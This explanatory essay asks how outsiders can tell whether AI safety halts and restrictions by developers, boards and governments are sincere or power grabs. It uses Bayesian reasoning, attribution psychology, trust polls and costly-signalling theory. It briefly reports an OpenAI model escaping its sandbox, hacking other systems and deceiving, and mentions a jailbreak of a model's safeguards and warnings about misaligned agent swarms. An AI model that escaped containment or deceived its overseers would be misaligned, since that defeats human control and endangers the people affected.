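# Showing that precautionary AI decisions are sincere and not power grabs

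## Precautionary decisions and the suspicion they meet

When companies that build advanced AI, or the boards and governments that oversee them, stop an AI activity for safety, onlookers often suspect another motive. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The investor Ron Conway called it a "Board coup", as Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) reported the next day in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*. In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, publicly supported slowing AI development. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, the White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed to the leading companies' incentive to arrange a slowdown that locks in their own advantage.

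OpenAI's board publicly complained about Altman's lack of candour and did not mention safety, but early accounts traced the rift to a dispute over how fast to build and sell AI. Anyone who wants to know why the board acted as it did, or why the companies did in 2026, has to infer the motive from the action, mostly without access to the people or evidence behind it.

### Terms

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make most of these decisions. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. These companies usually publish a safety framework that sets out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a danger level called "critical". In 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks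 first in AI safety standoff* reported.

A precautionary decision is an act that gives up or blocks an AI activity because of a possible harm not yet proved. The Astra case is typical in that OpenAI had not shown that Astra would hurt anyone. The term excludes recalls of products that have already injured their users and warnings that stop nothing. The reason for the decision may be one that the actor gives or one that others attribute to the actor, and it may be false. A precautionary decision that stops or delays training, release or use is a halt, whoever orders it.

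A decision is legible if an outsider can tell from the available evidence why the actor took it. Legibility is different from honesty. A board can act for the best of reasons and still leave the public unsure what they were. The reason may be obvious when a company drops an unprofitable product.

An actor is sincere if they would not have taken the decision without the safety concern, and strategic if they would have taken it anyway for money, position or control. How strongly the actor feels about safety has little to do with this distinction. A chief executive may worry deeply about AI and still be strategic about a particular delay, if the model was running late and would have been delayed anyway. An actor who profits from a halt may still be sincere, if the profit alone would not have led to it.

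### Five kinds of decision, and who would gain

Critics suspect different things of different acts, because each kind of act would hand power to somebody different if the safety reason were false.

A developer may withhold a model from the public as a precaution. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, a model adept at finding software flaws, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). The public did not get Fable 5, a version with extensive safety controls, until June, and Barlow (2026), in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, reported that early users saw the launch as a "preview of AI inequality". If the danger is invented, the chosen partners gain a head start and the developer gains the power to choose them. The developer also keeps the unreleased model for its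 own use.

A developer may pause training as a precaution. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. Amodei said the main purposes were to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more securely and to improve its alignment, roughly how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend. Giving a false reason for a pause would bring a developer less power than giving one for other precautionary decisions, since a pause by itself lets competitors gain ground. But pausing could give a company more credibility when it asks legislators to slow its rivals, and Amodei announced this pause in an essay that proposes such a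 law.

The stakes of refusing a customer are higher when the customer is a military. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions to the Pentagon's use of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) identifies them as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. If these concerns were a pretext, the refusal would have given a supplier a say in military policy. Hegseth made that charge, and the newsletter Public Notice quoted him as saying that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Customers have power too, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His statement was so broad that Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "a power play aimed at destroying the company".

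When a board removes a leader, the remaining directors gain control of the company's direction, at least until they appoint a successor. OpenAI's directors had a duty to pursue a non-profit mission of safe and beneficial AI, rather than the usual duty to shareholders, so people could see a vote to remove the company's leader as either fulfilling that duty or seizing power.

Finally, a government may order a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Officials who issue such an order gain control over who may use the technology. Two weeks later, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*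 (2026), the government had let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. The makers of competing models also stand to gain while an order lasts.

The September 2026 call for a slowdown is separate from these five kinds of decision. The caller gives up nothing until a law or an agreement follows, and that law or agreement also binds the caller's competitors.

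### The rival readings

The mildest suspicion is that the warnings are publicity, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists "hype" among the accusations that Anthropic's warnings and its advocacy of regulation have drawn. The essay's timing invited this suspicion because, as Olson noted, Wall Street was expecting Anthropic to file within days for a share offering that would value the company at $2 trillion.

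Other critics see a halt as cover for commercial or technical trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI both published further proposals on 30 November 2026, and few of the online replies were friendly. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means roughly "I really hope Google crushes them", quoted one user who thought OpenAI was begging for a freeze before its cash ran out. Another user told OpenAI that it wanted the whole industry to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. On this catching-up reading, a company that has fallen behind is buying time. These anonymous replies show how readily people suspect such motives, but they are not evidence about OpenAI's finances or models.

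Sacks and Gurley had the opposite worry, that a company in front would freeze its lead. A company can't be both behind and ahead of the same rival, so a critic who accuses it of both trying to catch up and freezing its lead has to say which rival it trails and which it leads. In a crowded field, it may well be doing both. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a broader accusation. The plaintiffs in an antitrust suit claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

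Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated firm shapes rules to its own advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Sacks had described a mechanism for such capture. Amodei's proposals include compulsory risk assessments and independent audits. Sacks objected that these are fixed costs, which a big laboratory selling a single family of models can absorb but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. His objection concerns the proposals' effects, so it would be equally strong if Amodei were sincere. The article also includes safety advocates' response that small models carry risks of their own, especially those that anyone can download and alter until few safeguards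 remain.

The most serious suspicion is that the actor is seizing control. Conway thought the target was a company, and Hegseth thought it was military decisions. In September 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker raised a broader version of this objection with the slowdown's supporters: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence."

### Why the motive is hard to see

Much of the evidence is secret. According to Anthropic, the government gave no specific details of its security concern in the June order. The company inferred from a verbal description, and from a report it believed was the basis of the order, that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The public had even less information. Companies also withhold information. Altman described OpenAI's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment", but ordinary users could not try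 those models.

It is also hard to prove that a successful precaution was necessary, because the harm it prevents never happens. In his September essay, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. If developers slow down and no such swarm emerges, supporters will credit the slowdown, sceptics will say there was never any danger, and both will cite the absence of an attack as evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay is even harder to judge from outside, because Amodei said explicitly that no incident had prompted it.

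Motives are also usually mixed. Baker, despite worrying about a few humans being in control, thought that Amodei was surely sincere, and added that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Anthropic's founders more or less planned for safety to help the business. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a strategy in which responsible practices attract recruits and, sometimes, customers, so that rival companies feel pressure to copy them. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, although being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. When a firm has arranged for safety to be profitable, outsiders have few chances to see the two conflict, and any case for Anthropic's sincerity would have to rest on the occasions when they did. Amodei maintains that there have been such occasions, on which Anthropic gave up revenue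 or a substantial part of its lead.

OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate safety motives from business motives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the pause was a legitimate effort and argued that without it still more of the company's researchers would leave. Keeping staff is a business motive, but here it depends on a safety concern, because these researchers would be leaving over safety. When managers halt work only because their researchers are afraid, the company is sincere if anyone's concern is enough, but not if the decision-maker must be concerned too.

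### Sincere, correct, entitled

Disputes over these decisions tend to conflate whether the decision was sincere, whether it was correct (a good response to the risk, given what the actor could know), and whether the actor had the right to make it. Any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

Some of Amodei's sharpest critics do not question his motives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, commends Amodei for setting out his argument in public but disagrees with him about what would work. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible. Lifland argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. This is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require a deal with China.

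The Pentagon's public case against Anthropic was mostly about who was entitled to decide how the military uses AI. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for either of the disputed purposes and objected to any company dictating terms on operational decisions, Breaking Defense reported. That objection would apply even if Anthropic were sincere and right about both dangers.

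Anthropic kept the questions of process, merits and sincerity separate when it responded to the June order against it. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and it said this order did not meet that standard. It also thought the order was wrong on the merits, because the jailbreak demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It did not question the officials' sincerity and called the affair a misunderstanding.

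WilmerHale, the law firm that a committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board hired to review Altman's removal, made separate findings about the decision and the directors' good faith. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is weaker than concluding that the removal was a mistake. O'Brien and Hadero reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters the review had also found that the old board acted "in good faith". WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) covered the dispute over this finding, in which former directors maintained that safety concerns had made the removal necessary. If WilmerHale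 was right, the directors were honest about their reasons but safety was not among them, so they do not meet the definition of a sincere actor despite their good faith.

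## How observers infer motives from a halt

Someone who hears that a company has halted work on a model can start from two judgements. One is how likely they already thought it was that the company was sincere. The other is how much more readily a sincere company would have halted in that situation than a strategic one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two:

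posterior odds of sincerity = prior odds of sincerity × P(halt | sincere) / P(halt | strategic)

The prior odds are the odds before the halt, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. P(halt | sincere) is the probability that a sincere company would halt in these circumstances, and P(halt | strategic) is the probability that a strategic one would. The likelihood ratio is P(halt | sincere) divided by P(halt | strategic). Real companies usually have mixed motives, so the two types are a simplification.

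### A worked example

Suppose an observer gives a developer a 0.3 probability of being sincere rather than strategic. The developer then delays a release and cites safety. The observer thinks a sincere developer would do this with probability 0.8. The observer gives a strategic developer a probability of 0.4, because its model may have been late anyway or the delay may be good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of sincerity double from 0.43 to 0.86. This raises the probability of sincerity to 0.46, so the observer still thinks the developer is more likely to be strategic than sincere.

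Now suppose the halt has features that a strategic developer would avoid, such as a promise to let outsiders with no stake in the company check the danger. If these features cut the probability of a strategic halt to 0.05, the ratio is 16 and the observer's belief rises to 0.87.

A more distrustful observer, who starts at 0.1, would reach only 0.18 after the plain halt and 0.64 after the halt with the extra features. Reaching 0.87 would take a ratio of about 62, which means a strategic developer would have to make such a halt only about 1.3% of the time.

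A developer that wants people to believe its halt is sincere should add features to the halt that a strategic developer would avoid, and a distrusted developer needs more of them. Insisting more loudly that it is sincere will not help much, because a strategic developer could do the same. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because they are as easy to make when false as when true.

The features must not deter sincere developers too. If they were so burdensome that a sincere developer would accept them only 10% of the time, the ratio would fall from 16 back to 2, and the halt would be no more informative than the plain one. How informative a halt is depends on how differently the two types respond to a burden, rather than on the size of the burden.

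Once observers know that such features are available, leaving them out can count against a developer. Suppose the sincere developer's 0.8 probability of halting splits into 0.6 with the features and 0.2 without them, and the strategic developer's 0.4 splits into 0.05 and 0.35. The strategic developer is then more likely than the sincere one to halt without the features, so seeing such a halt should lower the first observer's belief from 0.3 to 0.20. The drop would be smaller if the observer knew of a good reason to leave the features out, such as a security risk in showing outsiders the evidence.

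An observer learns less from a repeated plain halt than from the first one. Three halts with a ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by eight and take the first observer from 0.3 to 0.77 only if each were independent evidence. A developer that halts to look responsible to legislators will do it three times for the same reason, so the second and third halts add little evidence.

Many public arguments about motive concern P(halt | strategic), the probability that a company acting strategically would halt. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". If he meant that a company with no safety concern would have behaved the same way, and he is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their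 mind about Anthropic. But Altman runs a competitor and would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, so his remark is also weak evidence.

### Discounting, and speaking against one's interest

The rule describes how observers ought to reason about motives, and it resembles a well-known psychological account of how people actually do. In *The Processes of Causal Attribution*, Kelley (1973) set out the discounting principle, by which people give a cause less credit for an act when other plausible causes are also present. Under his augmentation principle, people give a motive more credit when the actor had to accept sacrifices or risks to act on it. These principles suggest that observers would give safety less credit for a halt if the developer's model was already late, and more if the halt came just before a profitable launch.

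In building his theory, Kelley drew on earlier experiments, including one by Thibaut and Riecken (1955). Each participant asked two people for help, one of high status and one of low status. Both people were working with the experimenters, and both agreed. Participants tended to think that the high-status person had wanted to help and that the low-status person had given in to pressure. Pressure was a second plausible reason for the low-status person to agree, but not for the high-status person.

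Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, tested how persuasive a speaker is when he argues against his own interest. Participants read a newspaper interview in which a convicted criminal argued for either stronger or weaker courts. Others read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal had no persuasive effect when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, cites the result to illustrate that people tend to trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

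Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. His background may bias what he believes, and his audience may bias what he is willing to say. Participants read a political candidate's speech that favoured environmental protection over a company's interests. Beforehand, some had learned that the candidate had a background in business or environmentalism, and others that his audience was pro-business or pro-environment. In both cases the speech was more persuasive when it went against what this information had led them to expect. A Lumen Learning course text cites this work to explain why audiences may discount an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case.

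An observer may doubt that an AI developer's halt is correct, or may doubt that it is sincere. If the observer thinks the safety staff believe in the danger because the company hires people who believe in it, that is a reason to doubt that the halt is correct. An observer who thinks the chief executive is telling legislators what will win them over has a reason to doubt that it is sincere.

A developer that calls its own product dangerous is less clearly speaking against its interest than the criminal who asks for stronger courts. Everyone knows that criminals lose from stronger courts, but people disagree about whether Anthropic loses by calling a model dangerous, since the warning also advertises the model's power. A developer would be speaking more clearly against its interest if it admitted that a rival's safeguards were better than its own. The two experiments also measured whether readers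 changed their opinions about courts and pollution after reading one short text. They cannot show how far people would trust a large company they had heard about for years, while its rivals offered other explanations for what it did.

### How much people think self-interest explains

Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, found over five studies that people tend to exaggerate how far self-interest drives others. In one study, they asked students whether they would give blood for nothing or for $15, and what share of their fellow students would agree to each. The students predicted that payment would raise the share of willing donors from about a third to about three-fifths, but the share who said they would donate themselves rose only from just over 60% to just over 70%. Other studies in the series found similar gaps between the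 actual and predicted effects of belonging to a group that stood to gain or lose from a policy.

If observers make the same mistake about AI developers, they will start out thinking sincerity is less likely than it is, and they will assume that any profit from a halt explains it. When a halt costs the developer money, they may look for a hidden profit, and in a business as complicated as AI they will often find a candidate. Such a halt should instead impress them more than it impresses other people, because they least expect a company to give up money.

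It isn't clear that assuming self-interest is a mistake when the actor is a company. Unlike a blood donor or a student, a developer has investors who expect a return and managers who can lose their jobs for failing to provide one, so self-interest may well explain more of its behaviour than of theirs. Miller and Ratner's results are a reason to check a cynical assumption against what a developer has given up, but they don't show how far to correct it.

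Miller (1999) also argued that people follow a norm of self-interest. They expect one another to act selfishly, so they often give selfish-sounding reasons even for acts that had other causes. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes the belief behind this norm as a widely accepted, pseudo-scientific folk theory. When managers tell investors that a safety pause will help keep staff, an outsider may take the business reason to be the real one. On Miller's account, sincere managers might say the same thing because investors expect that kind of reason, so the explanation is weaker evidence of a strategic motive than it looks.

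### When observers suspect an ulterior motive

People tend to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation fully explains, as Gilbert and Malone (1995) discuss in *The Correspondence Bias*. In the classic demonstration, Jones and Harris (1967), *The Attribution of Attitudes*, participants read student essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writers' real attitudes on a scale from 10 (most opposed) to 70 (most favourable). When they believed the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were 59.6 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for the anti-Castro one. When they knew that an instructor had assigned the side, the estimates were still 44.1 and 22.9. An assigned essay contains almost no information about its writer's views, so these two estimates should have been nearly equal.

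People are less likely to take an act at face value when they suspect an ulterior motive. Fein, Hilton and Miller (1990), in *Suspicion of Ulterior Motivation and the Correspondence Bias*, had participants judge whether a writer believed what he had argued in an essay. Some were told that he had no choice of side. Others were told that he chose freely but wanted to impress a professor who held strong views on the question. Either story could explain the essay even if he didn't believe it, but the first group still tended to think he did, while the second mostly withheld judgement. Fein (1996), in *Effects of Suspicion on Attributional Thinking and the Correspondence Bias*, ran further experiments and concluded that suspecting an ulterior motive makes people think harder about the possible causes of an act.

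The suspicious readers behaved as if the likelihood ratio in the updating rule were close to 1. They did not conclude that the author believed the opposite of what he had written. If people judge developers in the same way, a halt with an obvious commercial benefit will leave many of them undecided, and the developer will need to give them further evidence. The experiments also suggest that a developer might get undeserved credit for a halt that it had no choice about. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, it was complying with a government order, so the shutdown was not evidence of whether Anthropic itself was worried.

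These participants were judging a student they knew nothing else about. Most people who follow AI closely already have an opinion of Altman or Amodei, and that opinion affects how they interpret even an expensive gesture.

### How earlier opinions colour a costly gesture

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied how people interpret costly concessions, using the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In two survey experiments on members of the American public, the people most likely to change their beliefs about Iran were those who needed reassurance the least, and the concessions drove opinions further apart. Theorists of international relations, by contrast, often treat such concessions as if their meaning were plain to everyone.

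Some of this would happen even if everyone followed the updating rule. After the plain halt in the worked example, the observer who began at 0.3 gains 0.16 and the one who began at 0.1 gains only 0.08, so the gap between them widens even though both read the evidence in the same way. But if such evidence kept coming, both would approach certainty and the gap would close. Kertzer and colleagues attribute their result to motivated scepticism, the habit of scrutinising unwelcome information more harshly than welcome information. A motivated sceptic also changes the likelihoods. When a developer lets in outside reviewers, the sceptic decides that they must be friends of the company, so no amount of similar evidence will bring the two observers together.

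An expensive halt may therefore be least likely to persuade a developer's critics, who are usually the people the developer most needs to persuade. The parallel with Iran is imperfect because Americans' views of Iran had hardened over decades and closely followed their wider beliefs about foreign policy, whereas many people do not yet have a firm view of any AI company.

Committees may be less willing than individuals to change their judgments. In a large experiment on how groups judge an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. They suggest that in small groups, first impressions may matter more than any later signal. Boards, legislative committees and regulators also judge AI developers in groups. If they behave as these groups did, a developer's reputation before a halt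 will matter more to them than how it carries out the halt. But the experiment tested judgments of resolve rather than sincerity, and its participants could not demand documents as a regulator can.

### Surveys on trust in AI companies, 2025 and 2026

Recent polls give a rough idea of the prior that American developers face. At the end of September 2026, after Altman and Amodei had called for a slowdown, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. These shares of people do not translate directly into a probability that any particular developer is sincere, but they make 0.1 or 0.3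 look more realistic than 0.5 as a starting point for much of the public.

Amodei thinks the causes of this distrust go back decades. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, and denied that AI leaders' warnings were the main cause. He has an interest in that conclusion, because he has issued many of the warnings. Still, suspicion of the companies extends well beyond their safety claims. In a CBS News poll, large majorities of Americans said that one reason AI companies encourage people to use AI is to give themselves more power. People who suspect that motive when a company promotes AI may also suspect it when the company holds AI back.

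People can support a halt without trusting whoever orders it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, a far larger share than trusted the developers' leaders. Someone other than the developers would set the standards, so a person could support them while distrusting all of those leaders.

A slowdown might raise trust, according to people's own predictions. A poll by Just Capital (2026) found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that developers could evaluate each model more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Among people who use AI every day, 72% said it would increase their trust. That resembles the pattern in the Iran experiments, since daily users presumably need less reassurance about AI. But respondents were guessing how they would react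 to a slowdown in general, and trusting a model is different from believing that the company behind it is sincere. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) addressed motive more directly by asking whether respondents trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". The researchers averaged the answer with two others, about trust in AI companies and about developers' ability to control their systems, so their measure of trust mixes motive with competence.

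Other researchers have tested messages rather than general attitudes. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as reasons to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and practised deception. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped seeing warnings of future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

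This fits the idea that people discount warnings from those who may profit by them, since the credibility of an incident that outsiders can confirm depends less on the motives of whoever reports it. The evidence is thin, however, because Engagious did not report how many people took part and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction. The tests also measured whether people believed in the danger, and people would need to know more than that to judge whether a developer had halted because of it.

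*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI risk messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If the same holds for halts, a developer that stops training because it fears human extinction is giving the reason the public finds least moving, even if the developer is sincere. A sincere developer can't give a more popular reason instead, because that would hide its real one.

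In an experiment by the political scientists DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic policy misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party. This warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% compared with a neutral message, and transcripts indicated that it also changed how participants engaged with the chatbot. The participants were judging a chatbot's arguments about economics, so the 28% figure does not apply to a company's reasons for a halt. But if accusations against developers work in a similar way, a critic can weaken a developer's explanation with a short message, and the developer may need to take verifiable steps that require sacrifice to restore its credibility.

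## Which costs show sincerity

A sacrifice makes a halt more believable only if it is large enough to deter a developer that is indifferent to the danger, but not so large that it deters one that fears the danger. This depends on three amounts. The cost of the halt, c, includes lost sales, idle staff and ground lost to rivals. The private gain from the halt, g, includes publicity and favourable rules. The value the developer puts on avoiding the harm it expects is h.

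### The separating condition

For an indifferent developer h is zero, so it halts only if g > c. A concerned developer halts if g + h > c. A halt therefore tells the two apart only when

g < c < g + h

If the halt costs less than g, both developers halt. If it costs more than g + h, neither does, so a developer that carries on is not necessarily indifferent.

The condition also matches the definition of a sincere actor, because a developer's concern changes its decision only when c lies between g and g + h.

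Suppose a halt would cost $300 million and bring in publicity and favourable rules worth $100 million. The indifferent developer would lose $200 million by halting, so it carries on. The concerned developer also values avoiding the harm at $500 million, so it counts halting as a $300 million gain and halts. At any cost between $100 million and $600 million, only the concerned developer would halt.

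Outsiders rarely know these amounts. Suppose an observer knows that the halt costs $300 million but thinks g is equally likely to be anything from $100 million to $400 million. The observer would then see a one-in-three chance that g exceeds the cost, in which case an indifferent developer would halt too. The concerned developer would halt in any case, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the observer began with a 0.3 probability that the developer was sincere, the halt would raise it to 0.56.

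The developer could become more convincing without spending more if it gave up some of its private gain. For example, if it stayed out of the debate over rules that would burden its rivals, the observer might conclude that g was well below $300 million. An indifferent developer would then have had no reason to halt.

### Reputation attracts imitators

Part of g depends on what observers believe. A developer seen as sincere may find it easier to recruit staff, win customers and influence legislators, which makes halting more attractive to insincere developers.

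Suppose the $300 million halt brings in $100 million whatever people think, plus $400 million if everyone is certain that the developer is sincere, and proportionally less if they are less sure. If the public believed every halt, indifferent developers would all halt, since each would spend $300 million to gain $500 million. But a halt would then carry no information, so observers would go back to their starting probability of 0.3. The reputation would be worth only $120 million, and halting would lose money.

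At the balance point, observers give a halting developer a 0.5 probability of being sincere, which makes the reputation worth $200 million, so an indifferent developer breaks even by halting. With a starting probability of 0.3, this happens when every concerned developer halts and about 43% of the indifferent ones do.

To rule out imitators, the halt would have to cost more than $500 million. The concerned developer would pay up to $1 billion. The window is still $500 million wide, because its width is always h, but it now starts five times higher. So the more the public rewards caution, the more a halt must cost before the public can safely believe it is sincere. A regulator who only wants fewer dangerous models in use might not mind the imitators, since their halts reduce the danger too, but that reduction lasts only until the rewards end and the imitators resume.

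### Costs that are lighter for the honest

So far both developers have faced the same cost. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, introduced the standard model of costly signals, in which the signal costs some senders more than others. Employers can see a job applicant's education but not their ability. In a simple version, able workers produce 2 units of value and less able workers produce 1. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

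A less able worker who got the education would end up with 2 − y, which is worse than 1 if y is above 1. An able worker would end up with 2 − y/2, which is better than 1 if y is below 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, only able workers benefit from meeting it, even if the education teaches them nothing useful. If y is 1.1, able workers can show their ability at a cost of only 0.55.

A sincere developer should look for burdens that would weigh more heavily on a strategic one. Opening its internal records to inspectors might be one. This would take some staff time and sacrifice some secrecy in any case, but it would do far more damage to a company whose records contradicted its public explanation. Simply losing money doesn't signal sincerity in this way, because the loss is no smaller for an honest developer.

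### When the cost falls

Political scientists have focused more on when the sender of a signal bears its cost. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon adapted Spence's ideas to relations between states and distinguished two methods. A state that sinks costs bears them at once, whatever happens next. A state that ties its hands ensures that it will incur costs later if it backs down. For example, it may make a public threat that would embarrass its leader if he failed to carry it out.

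Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Treating these differences separately gives four kinds of cost. The examples in the table apply them to a developer that promises a halt.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
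|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | None | Scrapping a half-finished training run |
| Reducible | At the start | It recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that an outside body returns once the halt has run its course |
| Instalment | Later | None | Years of fees for outside monitoring, under a contract it cannot cancel |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A contractual penalty for resuming early |

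Much of the cost of a real halt builds up week by week, as rivals catch up and the developer misses out on sales. A developer that announces an open-ended pause has therefore lost almost nothing on the first day. The later losses look like instalments, but the developer can avoid further ones by going back to work. Quek points out that a sender who can escape future instalments may need to tie its hands to make them credible.

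Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Even low reducible costs helped, however. If the same is true of AI developers, small sacrifices will mostly fail to build trust, but a refundable deposit might be a cheap way to gain some. Quek studied signals between states, though, and no leading developer has yet tried such a deposit.

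### Why reassurance costs the honest sender too

A state that means to carry out a threat can often make it without losing anything, because the public commitment would hurt only if the state backed down. A developer that halts, by contrast, is trying to convince people that it will not endanger them for profit. Scholars of international relations call this kind of signal reassurance.

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that reassuring others is usually harder than threatening them because the best-known ways to reassure harm even honest actors. A peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries, just as an aggressive state would. Similarly, a sincere AI developer that stops training loses ground to competitors that continue. Honest actors therefore hesitate to send strong signals and instead send weak ones, which are easy to imitate.

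Tying hands also works less well for reassurance. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking promises of restraint than for abandoning threats, or didn't punish broken promises at all. A developer's shareholders may react similarly, since few would complain if it ended a pause early and released a profitable model. Its safety researchers might complain or leave, so a promise to them could bind the company more tightly.

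Yoder says that a credible signal doesn't have to be costly to an honest sender, as long as it would be costly to a dishonest one.

### What *Decoding Intentions* found in AI companies

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the paper shortly before the board dismissed him.

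The paper's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. Building expensive test facilities is a sunk cost, while accounting over many years for how AI chips in data centres are used is an instalment cost. Investing in models that people can interpret is a reducible cost, because the developer pays up front but may recover the money later. CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender incurs a cost if it breaks its word. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has already incurred those.

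One of the paper's case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, a long account of the model's risks and the work done to reduce them. The paper treats this as a costly signal of concern for safety, but suggests that it may have been overshadowed by OpenAI's more conspicuous launch of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among competitors.

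Anthropic held back its model, Claude, until other companies had released products of similar ability. The paper called this a costly signal of restraint and classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. Few people noticed the delay, which Anthropic had explained in the middle of a long document on its website.

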